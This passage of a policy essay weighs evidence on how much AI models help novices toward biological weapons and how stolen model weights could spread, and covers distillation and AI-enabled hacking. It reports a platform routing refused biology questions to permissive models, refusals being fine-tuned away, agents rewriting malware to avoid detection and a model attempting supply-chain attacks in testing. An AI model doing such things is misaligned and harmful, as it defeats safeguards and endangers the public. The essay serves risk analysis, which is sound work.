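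### Plans for acquiring a weapon

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet. The others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed, which is roughly what someone who stole the weights would have. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic hired through SepalAI and Mercor.

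The internet-only group scored 25%. The group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% (1.70 times the internet-only score), and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% (2.53 times). Anthropic set its level of concern at 2.8 times, or a score of about 70%.

Opus 4's score had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. The bottom of that range is twice the internet-only score, and the top is about three times that score, which is over the line. Sonnet 4 would have stayed well under the line even at the top of its own range. So Anthropic could tell from the trial that Opus 4 was probably the more worrying model, but not which side of the line it was on. The multiple also depends on the internet-only group, which was just as small. If a few better planners had raised that group's score to 35%, Opus 4's 63% would have been 1.8 times as high.

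Everyone in the Opus 4 trial still made critical failures, although people with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer. These failures were presumably mistakes that would stop the plan from working. A plan can earn marks for most of its steps and still fail at one, so a score of 63% doesn't mean a 63% chance of getting a weapon.

Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also questioned Opus 4 over three days. They thought it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but made errors that would prevent many people from succeeding. They thought Sonnet 4 was similar to its predecessor. Other outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

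A similar planning experiment in 2023 found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a language model. Anthropic attributes the change to better models.

### Exams in virology

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers practical problems in a virology laboratory. Each question has several statements, and the person or model has to pick out all the true ones. Human specialists answered questions in their own fields, with internet access but no help from AI or colleagues, and scored about 22%. The score looks low partly because a single wrong choice loses the mark for that question.

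Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% on the VCT. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from 2026, scored 57%, according to *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests.

Beating specialists on the VCT was never enough to trigger ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so with a score of 40%, and Anthropic released it under the weaker ASL-2 protections. Anthropic now reports VCT scores only to track the trend. Two longer tasks, in which a model must design the laboratory work for acquiring a pathogen from beginning to end, separate ASL-3 models from ASL-2 models more clearly. The threshold for concern on both is 0.8 out of 1. By February 2026, the best scores on the two tasks were 0.89 and 0.91 for models under ASL-3, and 0.76 and 0.64 for models under ASL-2.

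All these scores are for models working alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices using language models. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They worked on questions and computer tasks from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. On the VCT, the novices scored 5% with the internet alone. With language models, they scored 28%, higher than the specialists.

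Across all eight tests, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. The sample was only ten people without a science background, who switched between working with and without AI as they answered the written and multiple-choice questions.

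The novices gained nothing measurable from AI on one test, a long virology design problem, where they scored 58% without it and 53% with it. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that explained the method. They suspect the models had less to add because participants only had to read the right source, not find it. The researchers also left out part of the instructions by accident, and the models sometimes refused to help, so the result is weaker evidence than it might seem.

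Almost 90% of the participants who used AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. This fits Anthropic's view that refusal training alone is a poor barrier. The result is only a weak test of Anthropic's filters, because only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4.

### Novices in the laboratory

In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out fairly basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It saw no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left Claude little room to help. Anthropic took the strong performance as a hint that tacit knowledge might be a smaller barrier than many experts believe.

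Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, alongside the non-profit Sentinel Bio. This appears to be the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which had the same two funders. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

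Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with isn't known to cause disease. Their only training was in safety and, before the groups were drawn, four hours on how to use language models. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. The staff who judged the samples didn't know who had used AI.

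Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). Because so few people in either group succeeded, the one-person gap isn't a good reason to think that AI got in the way or that it is useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

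The separate tasks provide a little more evidence. With AI, 69% of participants succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

AI was much less useful for assembling DNA. People who used the models put in their first requests sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right things, because the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group still tended to get further before failing. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

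Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes no effect and even some harm, although they put the probability of a benefit at 85.5%. They added this analysis afterwards because so few participants had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. Still, given the interval's upper limit, the trial should have detected the effect if mid-2025 models had made novices five or ten times as likely to succeed at an ordinary laboratory task.

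### Why the results differ

| Test | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Weapon plan with Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Core laboratory sequence (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Differences in how well people did without AI explain part of this pattern. More than half the novices could grow cells without AI, so even a perfect assistant couldn't have multiplied their success rate by more than 1.8. On the VCT, where they scored 5% without AI, their score could have risen nearly twentyfold. A large ratio may therefore only mean that people did very badly without help.

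That doesn't explain the core sequence, where almost everyone failed and AI had plenty of room to help. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices don't know enough to use the model well. In an exam question, the problem has already been identified and described in technical language, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, explain it, and judge whether the model's answer makes sense.

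Zhang and colleagues found signs of the same difficulty without any laboratory work. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices using AI scored 25%, so the novices' answers left out much of what the models could provide.

Mistakes matter less in a graded plan than in laboratory work. The novice still has to ask good questions, but graders can credit a sensible step even if the one before it would have failed. In a laboratory, a failed step usually prevents the later steps that depend on it.

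Some skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and the people who used AI most were no more successful at growing cells than the rest. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to see the models as less helpful, while the people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

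The trial was easier than a real weapons project because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and let people attempt the tasks separately instead of combining the tasks into one project. It was harder because participants had only about 156 hours and weren't allowed to study at home, whereas Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold assumes funding and up to a year. Someone with a year might learn to use the models properly, or might find the right videos and learn without the models.

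As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial in which novices used a 2026 model. Newer models score higher on virology exams and may make fewer of the mistakes that held people back in DNA assembly. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Their trial also gives good reason not to assume that a higher exam score means a similar gain in the laboratory.

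### Acting before the evidence was in

Anthropic activated ASL-3 nine months before Hong and colleagues published their results. Its policy required it to act once it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and the planning score and the testers' reports kept it from ruling that out.

No experiment could settle how much a model would help someone without expertise make a weapon, because the participants would have to make a real one. Anthropic has to test its models on safer tasks that need similar skills, and it doesn't know how skilled a real attacker would be. Anthropic also says that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it.

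Waiting for a clear answer would have meant delaying the release or going ahead with weaker protection. It was reasonable for Anthropic to act despite the doubt, because skipping a necessary precaution would have been much worse than taking an unnecessary one. An unnecessary precaution would have wasted some money and staff time and blocked some innocent questions. Without a necessary one, a thief might have stolen a copy of the weights, and learning later that the precaution was needed would not have undone the theft.

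But a precaution of this kind is hard to end, because a small trial that doesn't show a model helps can't rule out that it does. The laboratory trial turned out to be too small to do so. Anthropic has also stopped running the planning trial on its best models. It assumes that any model about as capable as Opus 4 needs ASL-3, and saves the expensive trials for weaker models that might not. This is sensible if the aim is only to choose a level of protection, but it leaves Anthropic with less direct evidence of how much its strongest models help novices than it has for Opus 4.

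Anthropic has nevertheless become more willing to say that its models have reached the threshold for known weapons, now called CB-1. In February 2026, it was still highly uncertain whether they had. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of its later assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, gives the verdict as "likely crossed". In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, according to a copy of its system card (the document it publishes with a new model) titled *claude fable 5*. In July, it did the same for Claude Opus 5, which it had not placed in CB-2, the higher category for novel weapons.

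Anthropic doesn't reach this view of every new model. It was uncertain about Claude Sonnet 5, also from June, but judged that the model gave limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons.

Treating a model as having CB-1 capabilities is a decision about safeguards, and Anthropic could make it without a trial showing that novices succeed more often with the model's help. There is strong published evidence that models give novices better answers and plans, but only weak evidence that they help novices complete the practical work. When the weapon could start a pandemic, this seems to me enough to justify keeping copies without safeguards away from novices.

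### Trained staff

A state weapons programme would employ people with the training that these novices lacked, so the trials can't measure what the programme would gain. In arguing for excluding states, Anthropic assumes that such people need less help, which is surely right for basic laboratory skills. But they might also make better use of the help they get. A trained biologist would be more likely to catch the wrong DNA sequences that misled the novices, and would know what to ask next. Virology specialists also scored less than half as much on the VCT as the best models, so they may have plenty to learn.

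The comparison between novices and states also depends on how much a model helps novices. In the invented example of 200 novice groups, an unguarded model made each group ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the true figure were 1.4 times, as in the pooled laboratory estimate. Wide access would then add 0.008 catastrophes a year instead of 0.18, which is still eight times as much as a theft by the state. But a theft by one novice group would add only a twenty-fifth as much as a theft by the state. These numbers are unreliable, because success at a laboratory task is a poor measure of success at an attack and newer models may help novices more. The example does show that weak results for novices don't support a developer's case for leaving states out.

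Anthropic has changed its view of what better-equipped groups could gain. In the same June 2026 system card, *claude fable 5*, it wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

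## When stolen weights reach people other than the thief

A government can have good reasons to steal an AI model even if it doesn't want a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking group, which the company links to Russian state espionage, that used Claude at every stage of its operations against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Whenever security software detected the group's malware, the group's AI agents rewrote it until it went undetected. Anthropic could disrupt the group because it was using Claude through Anthropic's service, but the group could have carried on if it had been running a stolen copy.

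Anthropic leaves out state thieves on the grounds that the model would add little to the harm they can already do, but this covers only the state's own use. If a state steals the model to use in hacking and a copy later reaches a terrorist group, the state's existing expertise in biology is irrelevant. This is the most serious objection to choosing which thieves to stop by what they would do with the model themselves.

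### Ways a copy could get out

A government could publish the weights, perhaps to embarrass the United States or ruin a foreign competitor's business. Most governments would probably rather keep the advantage to themselves. A company that received the weights from its government might be more tempted to publish them, since releasing a modified version under its own name could win customers.

A sale is more likely to come from a corrupt official or a contractor than from the agency itself. A market for illicit access to Claude already exists. Anthropic found resellers who supply access in countries where it doesn't offer Claude, and criminals who used one stolen account key for about three weeks. A seller of weights would have reason to limit the number of buyers, because each buyer could resell copies at a lower price.

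A government could also give the model to a group it sponsors. States have armed such groups for decades, but there is no well-documented case of a state giving one a biological weapon, presumably because it would fear retaliation if anyone traced the weapon to it. A state might be less careful with a model, which has many other uses. An official who gave a militia a model for propaganda or hacking might not consider that it could also help the militia make a biological weapon.

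Finally, somebody could steal the weights from the first thief. An agency that wanted to use them widely would probably give copies to several institutes and contractors, and each copy would need guarding. Even agencies that are good at stealing secrets sometimes fail to protect their own. In 2017, WikiLeaks published hacking tools that a programmer, Joshua Schulte, had taken from the CIA. In 2024, internal files from i-Soon, a company that hacks for the Chinese government, appeared on a public website.

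### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began posting hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). It tried to auction the rest, attracted very little money, and in April 2017 gave away a set of tools for breaking into Windows computers. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed only a month earlier.

On 12 May 2017, attackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a program that spread by itself between computers, locked files and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England had to cancel appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. They blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, a more expensive attack that used the same tool in June.

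One of the world's most capable intelligence agencies lost control of its own secret tools, and an enemy was using them within a month of their publication. The case also shows that a failed sale can lead to publication, since the Shadow Brokers published the tools after failing to sell them. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were.

The EternalBlue leak is a weaker precedent for who ends up with a stolen copy. Ordinary criminals used the tool too, but states were apparently behind the two most damaging attacks. This isn't evidence that a leaked tool will reach a small group that wants mass casualties, although nothing prevented such a group from downloading EternalBlue.

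A model would also be harder to pass around than the NSA's tools, which would fit on a memory stick. Two terabytes of weights would take about two days to download at 100 megabits a second. That is inconvenient, but hobbyists already download open-weight models of several hundred gigabytes.

Getting enough computing power is a bigger obstacle. An ordinary laptop can run a hacking tool, but two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of 25 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would lower that to about seven chips, though it reduces accuracy somewhat. Anyone can rent chips like these for a few dollars an hour each. A group with Aum Shinrikyo's money could easily afford them, but a student acting alone might struggle both to pay for them and to set them up.

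If someone ran the stolen model as a website, users would need no chips of their own, but the authorities could find the servers and switch them off. They would have much less chance of removing files from a file-sharing network, which has no central server. Meta sent takedown notices after one of its models leaked in 2023, but copies kept circulating.

An agency also risks exposing a hacking tool every time it sends the tool to a target, but it could use a stolen model for years without the weights leaving its building. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using some of the NSA's tools since at least March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers posted anything. Symantec thought the group might have captured them during an NSA attack.

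Nobody can repair a leaked model from a distance. With WannaCry, by contrast, Microsoft could protect everyone who installed its update, and a researcher stopped the first version within a day by registering a web address that the program checked.

### What a small chance of a leak adds

In the invented example used earlier, a state's own use of a stolen model added 0.001 catastrophes a year, while giving an unguarded model to all 200 novice groups added 0.18. Suppose a theft by a state has a 5% chance of leading, by whatever route, to all 200 groups getting a copy. On average, that adds:

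**0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009 catastrophes a year**

This is nine times as much as the state's own use. The table compares it with narrower kinds of spread, again with invented figures.

| What happens to the state's copy | Chance | Novice groups that get it | Added catastrophes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state uses it for its own programme | Certain | None | 0.001 |
| It becomes available to everyone | 5% | 200 | 0.009 |
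| Somebody sells it to several groups | 5% | 10 | 0.00045 |
| The state gives it to one sponsored group | 20% | 1 | 0.00018 |

Wide release adds the most risk, even though a gift to a sponsored group is four times as likely in the table. The estimate for the gift may be too low, because the state could also give the group money, a laboratory and a safe place to work. If that support made the model's help ten times as effective, the gift would add 0.0018 catastrophes a year, more than the state's own use would.

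The full 0.18 applies here because a leaked copy, unlike a public jailbreak, stays available.

The 5% is invented, like the other figures. But a developer who wants to ignore leaks has to believe the chance is well under 1%, and it is hard to be confident of that when intelligence agencies have had two or three well-known leaks in a decade. Those leaks don't show that 5% is right either, because agencies steal an enormous amount that never becomes public, and nobody outside them can count it.

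### Whether Anthropic would notice

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that theft followed by wide release was unlikely because the weights are hard to steal and the thief would have to make the model generally available "without our becoming aware and taking action ...". Anthropic redacted part of its explanation.

The difficulty of stealing the weights doesn't answer the objection when the thief is a state, because Anthropic's claim in the same report that most attackers would find the theft difficult excludes those "with nation-state backing". The reply therefore has to depend on noticing the release and stopping it.

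Anthropic would certainly notice if someone posted Claude's weights under the name Claude, and it could probably get a website that offered the model taken down. If novices need months of guidance, as Anthropic expects, a service that disappeared after two weeks would leave most projects unfinished. Anthropic says it isn't confident about this, because a novice might get a detailed plan in one session and then work from it alone. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using the model for as long as they needed.

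A quiet release would be much harder to notice. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly passed customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and presented the answers as Kimi's. The customers apparently couldn't tell, and Anthropic found out because the requests reached its servers. If Moonshot had been running a stolen copy of Claude, Anthropic would have received no requests.

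Anthropic has been slow to notice some problems even on systems connected to its own. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the company's second risk report, contractors used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to several models in April 2026. The models included Mythos Preview, which remained within reach for about two weeks. To its credit, Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody accessed any weights.

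Anthropic also pays outside firms to search the dark web for jailbreaks and leaked account keys. Its published list of what the firms look for doesn't include stolen weights, though part of that passage is redacted too.

The reply therefore holds for weights on a public website, but not for files that people have already copied. It also doesn't cover private sales and gifts, but these reach few groups and matter less in the calculation. Anthropic could better defend a low estimate of the chance of wide release by arguing that a state has little reason to publish what it stole.

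### When open models catch up

A leaked model adds to the risk only while it is better than the models anyone can download legally. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many AI tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

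Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic put under ASL-3, scores about 143 on the index. An open-weight model from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, scores about 146 and was released in July 2025, nine weeks after Opus 4. The margins of error overlap, so the two may be equally capable. If general ability were all that mattered, someone who stole Opus 4 that August would have gained nothing over downloading Alibaba's model for free.

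Open models are further behind on some tasks than they are in general ability. Epoch AI's summary page *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for judging furniture assembly from photographs. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which developers can prepare for. The lag in practical help with biology could easily be longer than four months.

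Suppose a state steals a model on the day of its release and the copy spreads immediately, but open models catch up four months later. The leak then adds a total of 0.003 catastrophes instead of 0.009 every year. The state's own advantage also ends after four months, which reduces the total from its own use to about 0.0003. The leak is therefore still nine times as bad as the state's use.

A delay before the leak helps Anthropic's case much more. If the stolen copy took six months to spread, open models would already have caught up, and the leak would add nothing. The newest files in the Shadow Brokers' first release dated from 2013, about three years before the group posted them, and hardly anyone would be interested in a language model that old.

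This defends the non-state limit better than the claim that Anthropic would notice a leak. But if open models soon give novices as much help as the stolen one, all 200 groups will have an unguarded model without anyone stealing it. Protecting the weights from criminals and terrorists would then also achieve little after the first few months.

### Safeguards on open models

How much open models add to the risk depends on whether their safeguards last. Users of an open-weight model can run it without filters and fine-tune away its refusals, just as a thief could with stolen weights.

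Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested the worst case by fine-tuning a copy to be as capable as possible in biology. The copy still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold. That was reassuring about gpt-oss, but Epoch AI scores the larger version of gpt-oss at 141 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, at 152. The same test on a model like Kimi K2.6 would be more informative now.

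Developers may be able to leave the dangerous knowledge out of a model. In 2025, researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute removed text relevant to biological threats from the training data of some small models. The models then resisted a good deal of fine-tuning meant to put the knowledge back, although they could still use such information when it was supplied in a prompt. A developer has to choose this method before training starts, and a competitor may not use it.

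Some users already turn to other models when Claude refuses. Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to its models from countries it doesn't serve. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutes. The platform's developer sent biology questions to more permissive models if Claude would refuse them, and added a test that failed if one of those questions reached Claude. Anthropic doesn't say whether the other models were open-weight. For these researchers, at least, the easiest way around Claude's safeguards was to use another company's model, and they still wanted Claude for the rest of their work.

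### Copying a model through its answers

A company can also copy much of what a model can do without touching its weights, through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. Anthropic says it has disrupted further campaigns by seven laboratories based in China since it first reported the practice in February 2026. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, made through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and peaking at nearly 3 million a day. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August risk report treats roughly 10,000 exchanges, about 1/15,000 of Alibaba's total, as enough for a successful attack if they also produce a real improvement in risky abilities.

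The companies mainly wanted help with reasoning, programming and long tasks, but Anthropic reports that in its own research, a distilled model could help people achieve dangerous biological capabilities even when the copied exchanges contained little biology. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Anthropic hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to check how much distillation increases biological capabilities, and it has a commercial interest in making distillation look dangerous. The claim is still plausible, because a model that reasons better will usually be better at biology too.

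Terrorist groups don't train their own language models, so distillation matters to them only if a company publishes the result. Some of the companies Anthropic accuses publish their models. Anthropic says that Zhipu (Z.ai) ran a campaign to copy hacking ability from leading American models before it released GLM-5.3. In October 2026, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cyber capabilities. It is hard to say how much the copying contributed to its ranking. But abilities may already be passing from a closed model to a foreign company and then to the public, which is the route a stolen copy would take.

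Anthropic has started to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. It summarises the model's reasoning, and on Fable 5, its best model on general release that summer, it also had a smaller model paraphrase the text Fable wrote between steps of a task. When Anthropic tested these defences by training models on the altered answers, gains in programming and hacking clearly fell, but results for biology were mixed. It described the defences as "not yet highly robust". Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking ability and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another company's model, whose safeguards its staff considered weaker.

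Distillation produces an imperfect copy, and only of a model the copier can access. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which it offers by invitation. Theft would produce an exact copy, and anyone who stole the weights of the public model, Fable 5, would also have Mythos 5, because the two have identical weights and differ in how much their filters block. Anthropic expects theft to become more tempting as it makes distillation harder and checks its customers more carefully.

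## Non-state attackers with state-level hacking ability

A developer that leaves states out of its security standard still has to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing its weights. The security this takes depends on how well those groups can hack, and AI models have become very good at hacking. When Anthropic listed the attackers it excludes, it assumed that only about ten non-state groups could devise novel attack chains using zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker). If AI gives many more groups this ability, a standard meant to stop criminals will need some of the defences that developers had reserved for stopping states.

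### How cheaper hacking changes the clause

Devising a novel attack chain has usually taken a team in which some members look for unknown flaws, others turn the flaws into working tools, and others run the intrusion for weeks or months. Few groups could afford such a team without a government's money. A model that did most of these tasks would make such attacks feasible for a small gang.

Anthropic excludes a non-state group from its security standard only if the group can devise these chains and also has state-level resources or backing. A small gang with a capable model would meet the first condition but not the second. Under a literal reading, the gang would still count as an ordinary criminal group, which Anthropic has promised to be highly protected against. The standard would therefore become much harder to meet, even with the same wording.

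Anthropic could instead exclude groups from the standard based on hacking ability alone. As AI made more groups skilled at hacking, more would be excluded, and eventually the standard would cover only unskilled attackers.

That reading also wouldn't fit Anthropic's reason for the exclusion, which is that the model would add little to the harm these groups can already do. A group rich enough to find its own zero-days could perhaps hire weapons scientists too, although Aum Shinrikyo had money and its biological attacks still failed. But a gang that gets its hacking skill from an AI model knows no more biology than before. The gang, or whoever bought the weights from it, could gain as much from the stolen model as any other novice.

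The risk of theft depends heavily on the number of capable groups. Suppose, for illustration, that each group independently has a 1% chance of stealing the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is about 10% with ten groups and about 63% with 100.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) partly anticipates this. It lists cyber operations, such as discovering new zero-day chains, as an ability that might call for stronger safeguards. But it sets no threshold for this ability and doesn't connect it to the estimate of ten groups that appears a few pages later.

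### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step exercise called The Last Ones, which AISI thinks would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. Across ten attempts, it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

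AISI has since tested newer models and built a harder network, Zero Energy. The table includes the later results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Simulated network | Reported | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
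| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 |

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are small networks with no defenders, and the models began with access to them, so success there is weak evidence that a model could breach a company that takes security seriously. Zero Energy is better evidence because AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, a security company, and didn't plant a way in. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra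 cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). RAND's lowest category of attacker, the amateur, has up to $1,000 for an operation, enough for five such runs. This comparison understates the cost of using the model in a real attack, because AISI's figure covers only computing, while RAND's budgets cover whole operations against real targets. It still suggests that an attacker's budget is becoming a poor measure of its abilities.

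Even Zero Energy was easier to attack than a defended company. It ran automatic protection software, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. One of the standard Windows protections was off, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. The models only had to gain administrator control of the research systems. A thief who had done that at Anthropic would still have to copy out terabytes of weights while staff monitored for theft.

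Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, is more reserved than AISI's report. Irregular concluded that attackers could use Astra to do meaningful damage to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. On individual tasks, Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% at evading detection, up from 51%. The evasion result is the more reassuring of the two because Anthropic's standard relies heavily on noticing a thief before the weights are gone.

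OpenAI's definition of its Critical level for hacking is close to Anthropic's description of the ten groups. A model reaches that level if it can find zero-days in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at this level. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra had found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself.

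If OpenAI's rating is right, anyone with unrestricted use of Astra has much of the skill that Anthropic attributed to about ten non-state groups.

### What criminals and activists have done

Criminals have so far used weaker models. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes hacking operations that used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and says it found no malicious hacking with its stronger Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic chose the cases in the report because they were notable, so they aren't typical of misuse.

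Several cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. In one intrusion, they started with a single stolen credential and gained full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. That is close to the size of a large model's weights, so criminals can already steal files of roughly that size from a company that doesn't limit outgoing data.

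A lone French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. With Claude's help, the hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used website platform, against at least four of the victims. A flaw in website software is far less than the chain of exploits needed to reach Anthropic's weights. But one person with stolen access to an AI model had found and used something close to a zero-day, which should be rare if the "about ten groups" estimate is right.

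Another group, Russian-speaking criminals who had previously stolen from hotel booking and financial companies, wanted AI models themselves. They broke into an AI vendor's test system, took the account keys it held, and then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. They said they wanted to use a Claude model before its release. They tried more than a dozen ways of getting it, but all failed, and they never got into Anthropic's own systems. Gaining access to a model isn't the same as stealing its weights, but the case shows that criminals will put effort into getting unreleased models.

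Anthropic concludes from these and other cases that criminal and state hackers now differ mainly in intent rather than sophistication. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a security standard that separates attackers by sophistication, but it goes further than the evidence. Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, and most of the victims had left familiar weaknesses open. AI let small groups attack more organisations faster, but the cases are not evidence that it lets them defeat strong security.

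The attacks that worried the authorities in autumn 2026 also fit this description. An FBI alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes ARTEX, a free program that connects AI models to hacking tools and automates much of an intrusion. The FBI says people with "minimal technical expertise" can use it to attack many targets at once. In one set of attacks, thieves seeking money stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The developer removed the program from its public page in October, but copies still circulate.

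Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Yet the NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting known kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. The change was in the attacks' speed, persistence and low cost, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, which also covers an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions that the prime minister said appeared to involve AI. Nobody has publicly identified the culprits, so the attack can't be counted as a criminal or a state operation.

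None of these published cases involves a terrorist group. That may be because terrorists haven't tried, or because nobody has caught them. A terrorist group could also buy a stolen model from criminals without learning to hack.

### Espionage groups

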